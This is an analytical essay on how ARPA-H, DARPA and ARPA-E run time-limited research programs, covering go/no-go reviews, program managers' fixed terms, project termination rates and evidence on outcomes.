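The program appears to be roughly on time, although ARPA-H announced the transition under a headline about fast-tracking. In 2024 the agency expected the first human trials in 2028. In April 2026 it said they would begin "next year" and were 18 months away, or about October 2027. The teams are a little more cautious. Columbia projects a trial in 2028, and Duke expects to be ready between October 2027 and April 2028. For Colorado, Casey gives both 18 months and 2028.

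The 2023 briefing scheduled human trials to start in April 2027, on the assumption that work would begin in October 2023. The awards came several months later. Measured from spring 2024, Phase 1 took the planned 24 months, and a trial in October 2027 would follow the planned 18 months of animal tests.

The five-year goal is more demanding, because ARPA-H told applicants that teams would complete the first human trial within the program. Rehab Management's *UCLA Health Awarded Up to $12.3M to Develop New Osteoarthritis Treatments* gives the same goal for Duke's team. Five years from spring 2024 is spring 2029. A trial that starts in October 2027 and lasts the planned 18 months would finish by then, but with no time to spare for regulatory delays or a shortage of volunteers.

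Columbia's schedule is tighter. Its implants have to stay stable in patients for 12 months, so the last patient would need surgery by about the spring of 2028. If the trial doesn't begin until that year, the team would have at most a few months to operate on everyone. If it began in the second half of 2028, the team would miss the original deadline even if every operation succeeded.

The teams also still face the harder review. The April transition to Phase 2 relied on laboratory and small-animal results, while the formal go/no-go decision depends on results in large animals. That decision was originally scheduled for the end of September 2026. If it comes twelve months after Phase 2 actually started, it would fall in about April 2027.

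### Testing quantum computers in stages

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) uses a similar process to determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. Quantum computers exploit the physics of very small systems and could, in principle, solve some problems that are out of reach for ordinary computers. DARPA considers one useful if its computing is worth more than it costs.

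Companies enter at Stage A, where they have six months to describe the machine they want to build. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) explains that companies spend the yearlong Stage B setting out a research plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In Stage C, a government team examines whether the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended. According to DARPA, a company can receive up to $1 million in Stage A, $15 million in Stage B and $300 million in Stage C.

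DARPA chose nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April 2025, after reading their abstracts and hearing daylong presentations (DARPA, 2025). Eleven had entered Stage B by early November. On 7 October 2026, DARPA moved four of the eleven into Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. Each uses a different type of qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the final stage through an earlier pilot program.

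Companies move through the stages at different times, and the other seven were still in Stage B a day later, so four out of eleven is not a pass rate. DARPA also removes a company from its list after the company completes a stage and restores it only once the next contract is signed. A company missing from the list may have failed its review or may be waiting for its next contract.

DARPA says it judges each company in QBI on its own merits, not in competition with the others, so all of them could pass, or none. The agency never has to drop a good design to meet a quota, but it also cannot know in advance how much the program will cost. If 20 companies reached Stage C and each received the maximum, the stage would cost $6 billion, well over DARPA's total budget for fiscal 2026. DARPA therefore promises to evaluate all viable approaches only as far as its funding allows.

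A no-go also has milder consequences in QBI than in NITRO. A university team that loses its ARPA-H award may have no other way to pay for the work. QBI adds funding and testing to research that companies are already doing, so a company that fails a review can continue with its investors' money. DARPA also reopened Stage A in March 2026 and allowed earlier participants to reapply if they had a new or distinct approach.

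The people who judge the machines are separate from those who build them. IBM (2026) says independent experts will test its hardware and examine its systems engineering and overall design. Independence matters because a quantum company has an incentive to be optimistic about its own plans.

DARPA set out to separate hype from reality, and it now estimates that at least one company will more likely than not build a useful quantum computer by 2033. Micah Stoutimore, who runs the program, described Stage C as the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof", but DARPA made its forecast before most of the testing in that stage.

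### When does a gate pay?

A review, or gate, saves money by stopping bad projects before their most expensive phase. It also stops some good ones by mistake. Its value depends on how well the reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones and how much money stopping a project would still save.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agency funds ten teams at $3 million each, with $1 million for the first phase and $2 million for the second. Two of the teams would succeed if they finished, but nobody knows which two.

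Suppose an agency funds ten projects, two of which would succeed if completed. Each project costs $1 million in its first phase and $2 million in its second. If the agency funds both phases of every project, it spends $30 million and gets two successes, at $15 million each. Now suppose it reviews the projects after the first phase, and the review passes 80 percent of the good projects and 30 percent of the bad ones. On average, 1.6 good projects and 2.4 bad ones continue. The agency spends $10 million on ten first phases and $8 million on four second phases, which comes to $11.25 million per success.

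If the review passes only half of the good projects, the agency spends less but gets much less for it:

| Review | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Total cost | Average successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
| Fairly accurate | 80% | 30% | $18 million | 1.6 | $11.25 million |
| Less accurate | 50% | 30% | $16.8 million | 1 | $16.8 million |

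The less accurate review is worse than no review at all, even though it still passes good projects more often than bad ones. To find the break-even point, let *g* be the share of good projects that pass and *b* the share of bad ones. The cost per success, in millions of dollars, is

(10 + 2 × (2*g* + 8*b*)) ÷ 2*g*.

If *b* is 30 percent, the review must pass about 57 percent of good projects (*g*) to match the $15 million cost per success of letting every project finish. If it passes fewer, each success costs more.

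The break-even point also depends on when the money is spent. If the first phase cost $2 million and the second $1 million, the fairly accurate review would only break even, because most of the money would be spent before the review. NITRO is closer to the original example, with the first phase accounting for about 40 percent of the maximum award at Duke and Case Western. With that split and the other numbers unchanged, a review has to pass at least 62 percent of the good projects to break even.

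QBI's costs come much later, with Stages A and B together making up about 5 percent of what a company can receive. With costs this late, a single review just before the last stage would be worthwhile even if it passed only 35 percent of the good projects. DARPA can therefore afford to let many companies into Stage A and misjudge quite a few of them afterward.

An agency could decide more accurately by holding the review later, when it has better evidence, but by then it has spent more. NITRO compromises by holding its large-animal review three years into a five-year program, after the tests that give the best evidence of whether a treatment might work in people but before the human trial.

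Cost per success can also be the wrong measure. The fairly accurate review saves $12 million and loses 0.4 of a success on average, or $30 million saved per success lost. If the agency has other promising teams to fund, the gate is still worth using. With the gate, the full $30 million would support about 17 teams and produce 2.7 successes on average, if the extra teams were as good as the first ten. But if there are no more good teams and a success is worth over $30 million, the agency should let all ten finish. A treatment that reversed osteoarthritis would be worth far more than that, so the case for a gate in NITRO depends on having a better use for the money.

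None of these percentages is easy to measure. An agency finds out which bad projects it passed when they fail in the next phase, but it rarely finds out which good projects it stopped, because nobody finishes them. DARPA has a better chance than most agencies of discovering that it stopped a good project, since a quantum company that fails its review may build the machine anyway.

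## What do fixed terms for program managers change?

Program managers at the ARPA agencies serve fixed terms, and many programs run longer than those terms, so the manager who reviews a project is often not the person who designed its program.

### How long do managers stay?

Congress set the terms at two of the agencies by law. ARPA-E appoints program directors for three years and can renew their terms. ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?* gives an initial term of three years, which the agency can extend to a maximum of six.

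DARPA program managers' terms have varied in length. In January 2009, DARPA told applicants to expect four to six years, and in 2016 it said that managers generally stayed for three to five. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, new managers now receive a shorter term of two years, with a possible extension to four.

| Agency | First appointment | Extension | Length of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
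| DARPA | 2 years | to 4 years | 3 to 5 years on average |
| ARPA-E | 3 years | renewable | about 3 years |
| ARPA-H | 3 years | to 6 years at most | 5 years for NITRO |

Few managers can take a program from first idea to final evaluation in one appointment. An ARPA-E program director who spends 18 months designing a program and choosing teams has 18 months left, while the agency's larger projects typically run for 36. A DARPA manager who launches a program after one year and gets the full extension has three years left, which is enough only for the shorter programs. ARPA-H tells applicants that handing a program to a new manager is customary.

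### Why do the agencies want people to leave?

The usual reason given for fixed terms is that they create urgency. DARPA prints each manager's end date on their ID badge. In a 2016 report on its own culture, DARPA described short tenure and rotation as probably its most distinctive feature and the most important contributor to its continuing innovation. According to *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment of ARPA-E, the agency's directors told the assessment committee that the limited term motivated them to work hard at finding promising ideas. But the directors had all accepted a fixed-term job, and anyone who disliked the deadline could have stayed away. The committee declined to draw strong conclusions from their accounts.

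Fixed terms also bring in new people. CNNMoney's *How DARPA stays innovative* (2016) put DARPA's annual turnover at 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent in most industries. ARPA-H says the most promising areas of health research keep changing, so it needs managers who will explore new ones.

An ARPA-E program director has only a few years to build a following among the researchers who depend on their funding. An official in the Department of Energy's electricity office told the committee that program managers there had typically served for a very long time and had developed constituents, which inhibited robust debate. A manager with many researchers depending on them may find it awkward to hear that their field no longer deserves funding.

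The agencies also hope that fixed terms will attract people who would never take a permanent government post. A university can lend a professor to ARPA-H and take them back afterward. Of the 16 program directors who had left ARPA-E by the time of the assessment, five had gone to universities, five to industry and two to other federal jobs, while four had combined these sectors. Directors could also support about 20 projects at a time at ARPA-E, whereas they expected that even a very large company would let them support only two or three.

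Joshua Elliott, a physicist, was about to take a year's leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up when a DARPA manager he had met once invited him to interview. He worked at DARPA from 2017 to 2023.

### Does a term limit effort or power?

A fixed term limits how long a program manager holds power, and the agencies expect it to make the manager work harder during that time.

Elliott describes this pressure in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. He says managers start thinking about their next program as soon as they sell one, because they have only a few years and want to get as much done as they can. His fixed term pushed him to take on more work without making him more selective, and he counts spreading himself too thin among his own mistakes. In his experience, a manager with eight programs and fourteen efforts to pass technology to users will start to let things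 slip, even with good support staff.

Managers lose their authority over projects when they leave. At ARPA-E, this includes program directors' discretion to recommend projects that outside reviewers scored poorly. Under ARPA-H's rules, former managers may start a company, but they may never represent it to the government on a specific matter they handled while in office.

Program managers can remain influential after their terms end. Stefanie Tompkins had spent 11 years at DARPA, including as a program manager, deputy office director and chief of staff, before she returned to run the agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Vet Stefanie Tompkins Takes Up Role as Agency's Director*. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, went on to lead the Department of Energy's much larger office for renewable energy and efficiency, where he introduced several of ARPA-E's practices, including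 limited terms for some key staff.

Managers' aims can also be much wider than their programs. Anne Fischer, a former manager, told DARPA in an interview that the job was less about managing a program than about changing a field or a technology. Someone with that aim is unlikely to drop it when they leave, but they lose the authority to spend public money on it and would need another job or sponsor to continue.

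### What happened when ARPA-E's directors changed?

The committee asked whether projects suffered when their director left. Its consultants, Goldstein and Kearney, limited their study of outcomes to 234 projects that had ended by December 2015.

About 70 percent of projects had at least one change of director. Projects averaged 0.89 changes, or about 0.3 a year. Twenty-one percent had frequent turnover, meaning at least one change for every two years of work.

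Goldstein and Kearney compared projects that had changed directors with those that had not, controlling for the type of organization doing the research, the size of the initial award and the project's planned length. They found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination. A change also did not predict whether a project finished with a green rating, for meeting its milestones, or a red one, for missing critical milestones. Projects that changed directors were more likely to produce a patent application.

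The National Academies concluded that these transitions were not harmful on average and might be beneficial. The conclusion that they were not harmful is reasonable but less secure than it looks, because ARPA-E stopped so few projects early that only a large increase in terminations would show up clearly in the data.

Timing also affects the comparison, because a project can change directors only if it is still running when its director leaves. Suppose a director oversees two three-year projects and leaves in month 20. If ARPA-E stops one in month 12, it counts as a project that never changed directors, while the one still running in month 20 counts as a project that did. Projects that changed directors would then have a lower termination rate even if the change didn't help them. Controlling for planned length doesn't solve this, because both projects had the same planned length.

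The patent result has a similar weakness. ARPA-E extended projects by half a year on average. A project with a long extension has more time to change directors and to file a patent application, so the two can occur together without one causing the other. A patent application is also a sign of activity, but many patented inventions never become useful products.

The ratings also depend on the director in charge, who assigns them each quarter and can negotiate changes to a project's milestones. A new director who replaced an unrealistic milestone with an easier one could improve a project's rating without improving its results. This might be sensible management, but it would hide any damage the handover caused.

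The study's largest limitation is that every director had a fixed term. It compares ARPA-E projects that changed hands with ones that did not, so it cannot show whether the agency would have done better or worse with permanent directors. If a deadline makes people work faster, it presumably does so on all their projects, including the ones they finish, so this comparison would not isolate that effect.

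ARPA-E also hires technical support contractors, partly to smooth the transition from one director to the next. The findings therefore describe turnover with some continuity among the staff, and an agency that replaced everyone at once might fare much worse.

### What leaves with the manager?

DARPA treats some loss of institutional memory as an advantage. Route Fifty's *How DARPA creates and sustains innovation* (2016) summarizes the agency's view that newcomers who don't know about past failures bring fresh ideas. This is sometimes right. If an idea failed 20 years ago because computers were too slow, someone who remembers the failure may be too quick to dismiss it today.

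But other ideas fail for reasons that still apply. Ranka kept seeing such ideas presented as new, so somebody has to remember what was wrong with them. Outsiders may struggle to find that person, since DARPA warns readers of its program archive that the managers and support teams may no longer be available to answer questions.

A program can also lose its strongest advocate when its manager leaves. New directors at ARPA-E spend their first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects while designing their own programs. They won the job by pitching their own idea, so the inherited work may get less of their attention. The ARPA-E results suggest that this doesn't usually ruin a project. They are less informative about transition, when someone has to persuade the military or a company to take up the result, because neither a green rating nor a patent application shows whether anyone has done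 this. Elliott describes the work as knocking on a thousand doors and navigating the politics of a bureaucracy. It often comes late in a program, when the original manager may have left.

Fixed terms also weaken accountability. An energy technology can take decades to affect the market, so its program director will usually have left by the time anyone knows whether it was worth funding. The agency can judge the director on whether they launched a program and managed it well, but not on whether it improved the energy supply. This encourages managers to start programs. A manager who sets a poor target may also have left by the time a team meets it and nobody wants the result.

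A successor has an advantage in judging a program because their own reputation doesn't depend on the original idea. But they can also blame a failure on their predecessor instead of working to fix it. In the ARPA-E data, projects with new directors were not clearly more or less likely to end early.

Managers sometimes correct their own mistakes without needing a successor to do it. Over four years, Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million on software that used older language-processing methods to find causes and effects in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of what his teams had built with a model adapted to the task. It worked just as well on the first attempt, and in some cases much better. He calls this a technical failure because he had not foreseen how quickly the field would move. He says a manager can also fail by misunderstanding the problem, asking slightly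 the wrong question or choosing the wrong moment.

Elliott's case does not show whether a new manager would have done better. Someone fresh from an AI laboratory might have seen the change coming sooner, but Elliott understood what the old system was for and could quickly tell that the new one did the same job. Under DARPA's current four-year limit, he might have left before he could make the switch.

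### Can ARPA-H find enough managers?

Because program managers leave often, the agencies must recruit constantly. ARPA-H wants 50 program managers. If each served one three-year term, it would have to hire about 17 a year to stay at that number. In July 2024, more than two years after hiring its first employee, it had 15 program managers. Renewing everyone for the full six years would halve the number of replacements, but bringing in new people is one of the main reasons for having terms.

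GAO found in December 2024 that ARPA-H interviewed qualified candidates for program manager over two to three months, during which they defended their program ideas before the agency's leaders and a technical team. ARPA-H had no strategic plan for its workforce. Its officials said hiring was difficult because the private sector paid more and the pool of diverse candidates with the right skills was small. GAO did not list the fixed term among the obstacles they cited.

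The fixed term could make recruitment easier or harder. A scientist gives up less income by taking a lower salary for three years than for a whole career, but a temporary post offers little security. ARPA-H can compete on pay to some extent, because the law lets its director set salaries as high as the President's $400,000. It also gave recruitment bonuses to six of its 66 scientific staff, without checking whether such incentives worked. GAO recommended that ARPA-H assess these incentives and write a workforce plan. ARPA-H agreed, but in September 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open.

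### Does a term bind if a successor takes over?

When a manager leaves in the middle of a program, the target, the budget and the agreements with the teams all stay in place. The successor doesn't have to pitch the program again. A manager's departure therefore does not force anyone to decide whether the work should continue. That decision still depends on the next go/no-go review or the program's own end date. (Restarting an AI agent with its predecessor's goal and notes would leave the same gap.)

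The manager of a new program must win approval from DARPA's leaders, but a line of research can continue through many programs and managers. The National Academies found that DARPA's offices pursue a strategic challenge for as long as it makes sense, often for decades, and that office directors coordinate the programs involved. Those directors also serve limited terms, but the agency can keep pursuing the same aim after individual managers and directors leave.

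Fixed terms are therefore better at preventing one person from accumulating power than at ending a piece of work. If an agency wanted a manager's departure to limit the work too, it could require each successor to justify an inherited program within a few months by answering Heilmeier's questions again. This would give someone with no stake in the original idea a formal chance to stop the program, but it would also use up several months of an appointment that, at DARPA, may last only two years.

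## How often are projects stopped?

In the letter that opens ARPA-H's latest budget request, director Alicia Jackson tells Congress, "When projects fail to meet milestones, we end them quickly." Managers at ARPA-E can also quickly terminate projects that fail to progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020).

The law behind ARPA-E is milder. According to the National Academies, program directors must recommend ending projects that fall short, but the recommendation goes to the agency's director. Congress also told ARPA-E to "just as quickly terminate or restructure" projects that miss their milestones, as quoted in Prysmian's *Insight* (2022), a cable manufacturer's magazine. A program director can therefore follow the law by rewriting a failing project's plan instead of ending the project. ARPA-E's records show that rewriting is much more common.

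### Few projects end early

According to the National Academies, ARPA-E terminated 25 of 440 completed projects, or 5.7 percent. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year.

The figure of 440 is puzzling because, according to the same chapter, ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015 and only 234 had finished. The 440 may include projects that were still running, some of which ARPA-E could have stopped later, in which case 5.7 percent is too low. If all 25 terminations were among the 234 finished projects, the rate was 10.7 percent. That is probably too high, because projects that ended early are overrepresented among the 234. A three-year project that began in 2014, for example, could be included only if it ended early. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

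Either rate is low given how often ARPA-E can stop a project. Teams report every quarter, and the program director can recommend ending the work each time. An average project lasts about eleven quarters, so ARPA-E ended a project at roughly one in every 100 to 200 quarterly reviews.

According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the National Academies' assessment lists several ARPA-E projects that looked potentially transformational but were stopped early because they could not reach their projected milestones.

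In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) give more detail on time and money for 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015, all from programs with a specific technical target.

| Average project | At the start | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.22 years | 2.72 years | +23% |
| Award | $2.14 million | $2.38 million | +11% |

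On average, teams received extra months without a matching increase in funds, so spending per year fell by about 9 percent. No project in this group was planned to last much more than three years, but the longest ran for five.

The averages include any projects that ARPA-E shortened or cut, so the expansions outweighed the reductions. The average budget grew by about 9 percent, which is more than terminations could have paid for. Stopping all 25 terminated projects on their first day would have saved about 6 percent of the money for the 440 projects, assuming the 25 were of average size.

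At least nine in ten ARPA-E projects therefore ended because their time ran out, often after an extension. An agency can run bounded work this way, but the closing date usually sets the limit, and the agency only occasionally stops a project early.

### Red, yellow and green

Each quarter, the program director rates a project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. In 2015, ARPA-E added a rating for progress toward the market. A green rating means the project is on track and meeting its milestones, yellow means it has missed some but can recover, and red means it has missed significant go/no-go milestones and may not recover. Across all quarters in the data, 55 percent of the overall ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red.

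The National Academies also report how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project had a 66 percent chance of being red again three months later. If that chance is the same however long the project has been red, the average red spell lasts

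1 ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 2.9 quarters,

or almost nine months.

The other figures suggest that actual red spells were shorter. If 7 percent of an average project's eleven quarters were red, projects averaged about 0.76 red quarters. But 61 percent of projects were never red, so the other 39 percent averaged about two. The gap probably arises because the table includes only projects that had a next quarter, while some red spells ended because the project did.

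Projects' ratings tended to worsen as they went on, which makes sense if most began green and the hard tests came later. Green was the most common rating, and 22 percent of green quarters were followed by a worse one. Applying the table to 100 quarters with the usual mix of colors gives about 15 downgrades and 10 upgrades. The National Academies observe that ratings were more likely to improve than to worsen, but they base this on yellow projects, which had a 21 percent chance of turning green and an 8 percent chance of turning red. The observation is misleading about projects in general.

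In their final quarter, 22 of the 25 terminated projects were red, probably because missed milestones were the most common reason for stopping a project early. But most projects that turned red were not terminated. If 39 percent of the 440 projects were red at some point, ARPA-E stopped at most 25 of about 172, or one in seven. If the right total is 234, about 91 were ever red and ARPA-E stopped roughly one in four. Both estimates assume that the ratings and the terminations describe the same set of projects, which the National Academies do not make clear.

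Even on the higher estimate, about three-quarters of the projects that missed a go/no-go milestone kept their funding to the end, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of ending failing projects quickly.

### What if two red quarters ended a project?

The National Academies consider a stricter rule that would require ARPA-E to terminate any project with two red quarters in a row. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many projects it would have ended.

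About 39 percent of ARPA-E projects turned red at least once. If 66 percent of those stayed red for a second quarter, a rule of stopping projects after two red quarters in a row would have ended about 26 percent of all projects. The other figures imply shorter red spells, which would lower the share to about 19 percent. ARPA-E actually stopped between 6 and 11 percent, so the rule would have ended about two to four and a half times as many.

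This calculation assumes that each project has only one red spell, and that a project's first red quarter is no different from later ones. It also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under the rule, which is the least plausible assumption. The program director chooses the project's color, so a director who wanted to save a project could call the second quarter yellow, or revise the milestone before the quarter ended.

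The rule would also have stopped some projects that later recovered. Applying the table four times in succession shows where a red project would stand a year later, if it were still running:

| Rating after one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Red | 26% |
| Yellow | 46% |
| Green | 28% |

These figures make recovery look easier than it was. ARPA-E had removed some of the worst projects, so they have no later ratings. A project could also turn green because its director had relaxed a milestone. Still, the National Academies confirm that some projects with consecutive red quarters improved and ran to full term.

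In return, ARPA-E would have saved just under $0.9 million for each project it stopped a year early, since the average project in the 2024 study cost about $220,000 a quarter. As with any go/no-go review, whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many of the stopped projects would have succeeded. The ratings don't measure this, because a green project is meeting its current milestones but may still never lead to a useful technology.

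The National Academies object that an automatic rule could end a project for reasons unrelated to its technology, such as a lead scientist's short illness or a family emergency. ARPA-E could solve that problem with an exception for illness. An exception for technical setbacks that the team believes it can fix would be harder to write, because nearly every struggling team believes this and some are right. Someone has to judge which teams are right, and a rule that allowed for that judgment would be close to ARPA-E's current system.

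### Poor performance prompts more changes than good performance

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study how program staff change projects under way. Staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. The paper treats these powers as "real options", a term adapted from finance for the right, but not the obligation, to take a step once more is known.

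The staff used these options often, especially to change timelines. Poor performance was more likely to prompt a change than strong performance.

Azoulay and colleagues, who include Goldstein and Kearney, report that projects with good ratings were likely to get larger budgets, and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to be terminated. The reviews therefore influenced who kept their funding. But ARPA-E almost never stopped projects that were meeting their milestones, so the risk of termination for those that missed them could be several times higher and still be small.

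Staff responded less to success, which is a little surprising. If one great result can justify many failures, one might expect an agency to watch for early signs of such a result and spend heavily on it. ARPA-E's staff seem to have used their options more to limit losses. This may be appropriate for an agency that expects companies and other funders to take over what works, but we can learn more from the data about how ARPA-E handles trouble than about how it backs its best projects.

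The 2020 study also found that projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term research outputs, such as papers and patents, than other projects of similar final size. Comparing projects by final size addresses the objection that smaller projects produce less because they have less money.

One explanation is that the staff judged well and cut the weaker projects. Another is that ending projects early reduced their output. For example, a team with a three-year plan might build its equipment in the first two years and run its main experiments in the third. If ARPA-E ended the work after two years, that team would have less to publish than one that had planned for two years from the start, even if the first team's idea was better.

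Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to choose risky projects, can make this kind of research funding more productive. The evidence is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because nobody knows what the reduced projects would have produced at full length. To find out, an agency would have to continue some of the projects it wanted to cut, preferably chosen at random.

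### Do revised milestones show learning or leniency?

An ARPA-E team meets its program director at least once a quarter. If the team has missed a milestone, they try to work out why. If they decide the target was too ambitious, they may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team has met its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder or bring them forward. In either case, they may also add new milestones.

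About 28 percent of projects had occasional changes of this kind, and another 17 percent averaged at least one a year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the database records only the creation and deletion of milestones and may miss edits to an existing milestone's target or due date.

The favorable interpretation is that these revisions show a team and its funder learning. A milestone written before the first experiment is partly a guess. Suppose a battery team promises a certain power output by month twelve and discovers in month five that its membrane dissolves. Pursuing the remaining milestones for that membrane would waste money. It would make more sense to set new milestones for a different membrane, although the records would then show that the project had failed to meet its original plan.

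Economic theory offers some support for this view. The National Academies cite Gustavo Manso, who argued in 2011 that short-term rewards and strict termination suit improving a known technology, while exploring a new one requires tolerance for failure and a long time horizon. A team that expected to lose its funding after one missed target would have good reason to promise less. A low termination rate could even mean that the threat of termination works, if teams hurry to fix problems after a red rating.

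The less favorable interpretation is that ARPA-E doesn't enforce the limit firmly and adjusts the test when a team is about to fail it. The changes in time and money support this somewhat, since expansions outweighed reductions. Program directors also have reasons to be lenient. They recommend the projects, rate them and renegotiate their milestones. In the sample Goldstein and Kearney studied in 2024, 55 percent of projects would have missed the cutoff if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by reviewers' average scores. A director who has overruled the reviewers to fund a team may be reluctant to declare it a failure two years later.

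ARPA-E's budgeting may add to the reluctance. Because Congress could eliminate the agency's funding in any year, ARPA-E sets aside a project's full budget at the start, often enough for three years. A director therefore doesn't have to find new money to let a weak project continue.

The best way to decide between the two interpretations would be to count how often directors made milestones harder and how often they made them easier. Similar numbers would support the learning account. If most changes made milestones easier after a bad quarter, leniency would be the more natural interpretation. The National Academies could not make this comparison. They say ARPA-E would have to record exactly why it changed each milestone, and researchers would also need a comparison group, which is extremely difficult to create in a government program.

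Probably some teams learned that their first target was unrealistic, some were glad to have an easier one, and in some projects both were true. The records show that some limits were firmer than others. Teams could often renegotiate their milestones and get more time, but their budgets grew proportionally less than their schedules. Projects still ended when they reached the extended deadline.

### No comparable figures for DARPA or ARPA-H

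Neither DARPA nor ARPA-H appears to publish a termination rate, and there are reasons not to apply ARPA-E's rate to them. DARPA's practice has varied considerably. According to Azoulay and colleagues, it mostly relied on choosing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s. Go/no-go reviews mattered more under Heilmeier in the 1970s and under Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, who made more use of milestones that a team had to meet for its project to continue. A single rate for all of DARPA's history would therefore average quite different policies.

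DARPA also has a more secure budget than ARPA-E and allocates money to projects year by year. A manager who wants to continue a weak project has to use part of the next year's money for it, which could make it easier to stop the project. This is only an inference from the budget rules, and no one can test it unless DARPA releases its project records.

ARPA-H is young, so few of its projects have had time to reach their later reviews. The performance overview in its fiscal 2027 budget request describes milestones and go/no-go decisions but does not give the number of stopped projects. Under ARPA-H's public guide to its programs, the agency may stop or redirect work if results fall short, which is softer language than in Jackson's letter.

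If ARPA-H publishes the rate at which it stops projects, the meaning of that rate will depend on what the agency counts. NITRO's later phases are options, so when a team finishes the first phase and gets no second one, the agency could record its agreement as complete even though the team has lost its place in the program. Counting only agreements cancelled midway would miss that team and understate how often ARPA-H stops projects.

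## Does the model do better than leaving scientists free?

Nobody has run a fair test of whether the ARPA model does better than leaving scientists free. That would mean taking a few hundred similar scientists, funding half of them on ARPA terms, leaving the other half to their own judgment, and counting the breakthroughs twenty years later. Researchers have instead compared ARPA-E awards with other existing awards, and counted earlier outcomes such as papers, patents and private investment.

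### Breakthroughs are too rare to count

Even twenty years might not settle the question. ARPA-E has funded over 1,700 projects since 2009, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Suppose two projects in a thousand transform an industry at a good agency, and one in a thousand does at a mediocre agency. If each funded 1,700 projects, the good agency would average 3.4 such successes and the mediocre one 1.7. These numbers are so small that, by luck, the mediocre agency would do at least as well as the good one about 30 percent of the time.

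David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, would judge the agency by its rare successes. He told Physics Today in 2020 that three companies with roots in ARPA-E projects were worth at least $1 billion each: the battery makers QuantumScape and Sila Nanotechnologies, and Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers microbes. Together they were worth $8.5 billion, about two and a half times everything ARPA-E had spent. Danielson loosely equated this with a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers.

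Such a verdict can depend heavily on one company. Ginkgo accounted for $4.2 billion of his total, about half. It went public in 2021 and had lost more than 90 percent of its market value by late 2024. A company's value also belongs to its shareholders, many of whom invested their own money, so it isn't a return to taxpayers in the ordinary sense.

Norman Augustine chaired the committee behind the 2007 National Academies report that called for ARPA-E. Ideally, he would count the tons of carbon that the agency's work kept out of the atmosphere, but he thinks that number is probably impossible to work out.

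### More papers and patents than other energy awards

*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) is the broadest comparison. It covers nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between fiscal 2010 and 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. Goldstein and Narayanamurti searched databases for the papers and patents from each award. Most of the department separates basic from applied research, but Congress set up ARPA-E to work across that boundary. They suspected that much energy research is more productive when nobody has to classify it as basic or applied.

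ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely than similar awards to produce both a paper and a patent. In an earlier version of the study, Goldstein and Narayanamurti estimated that the odds were at least five times higher. If 2 percent of similar awards led to both, five times the odds would mean that about 9 percent of ARPA-E awards did. They also found no sign that ARPA-E's inventions came at the expense of new scientific knowledge.

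This is a good result for ARPA-E, but the measure suits the agency. An award that leads to one superb paper and no patent scores lower than one that leads to a mediocre paper and a mediocre patent. Augustine says that some researchers file four or five patents where one would do, to impress their funder, while some large companies avoid patents to keep their work secret.

The comparison group matters too. Much of the department's applied research money comes from offices that plan further ahead than ARPA-E does. The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), for instance, allocates funds by drawing up roadmaps for existing technologies. When ARPA-E outperforms an office like that, its staff's greater freedom could be part of the reason, in which case the result would not be evidence against freedom.

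### Start-ups with and without ARPA-E money

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows companies instead of awards, using data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. ARPA-E had funded 25 of them in 2010, its first year of awards. The others were companies that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged, companies with EERE money, and companies with neither an EERE award nor a known ARPA-E application.

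The ARPA-E companies started with an advantage. By 2010, 56 percent of them had a patent filing and 56 percent had venture capital, compared with 38 and 18 percent of the rejected applicants. The researchers therefore adjusted for earlier patents and funding, and for each company's age and branch of technology. They also repeated the analysis on a smaller set of companies that closely matched the ARPA-E group.

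| ARPA-E start-ups compared with | Patents after the award | Business results after the award |
|---|---|---|
| similar start-ups with neither an ARPA-E application nor EERE money | about twice as many | no clear difference |
| start-ups with EERE money | more | no clear difference |
| rejected ARPA-E applicants | more | clearly better |

The matched data are consistent with ARPA-E companies patenting at 1.5 to 3.2 times the normal rate. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the EERE companies also had federal awards and patented no more than normal. But ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already inventive. Its program directors could also have encouraged companies to file for patents, since they can change or end an award and the agency likes to advertise its patents.

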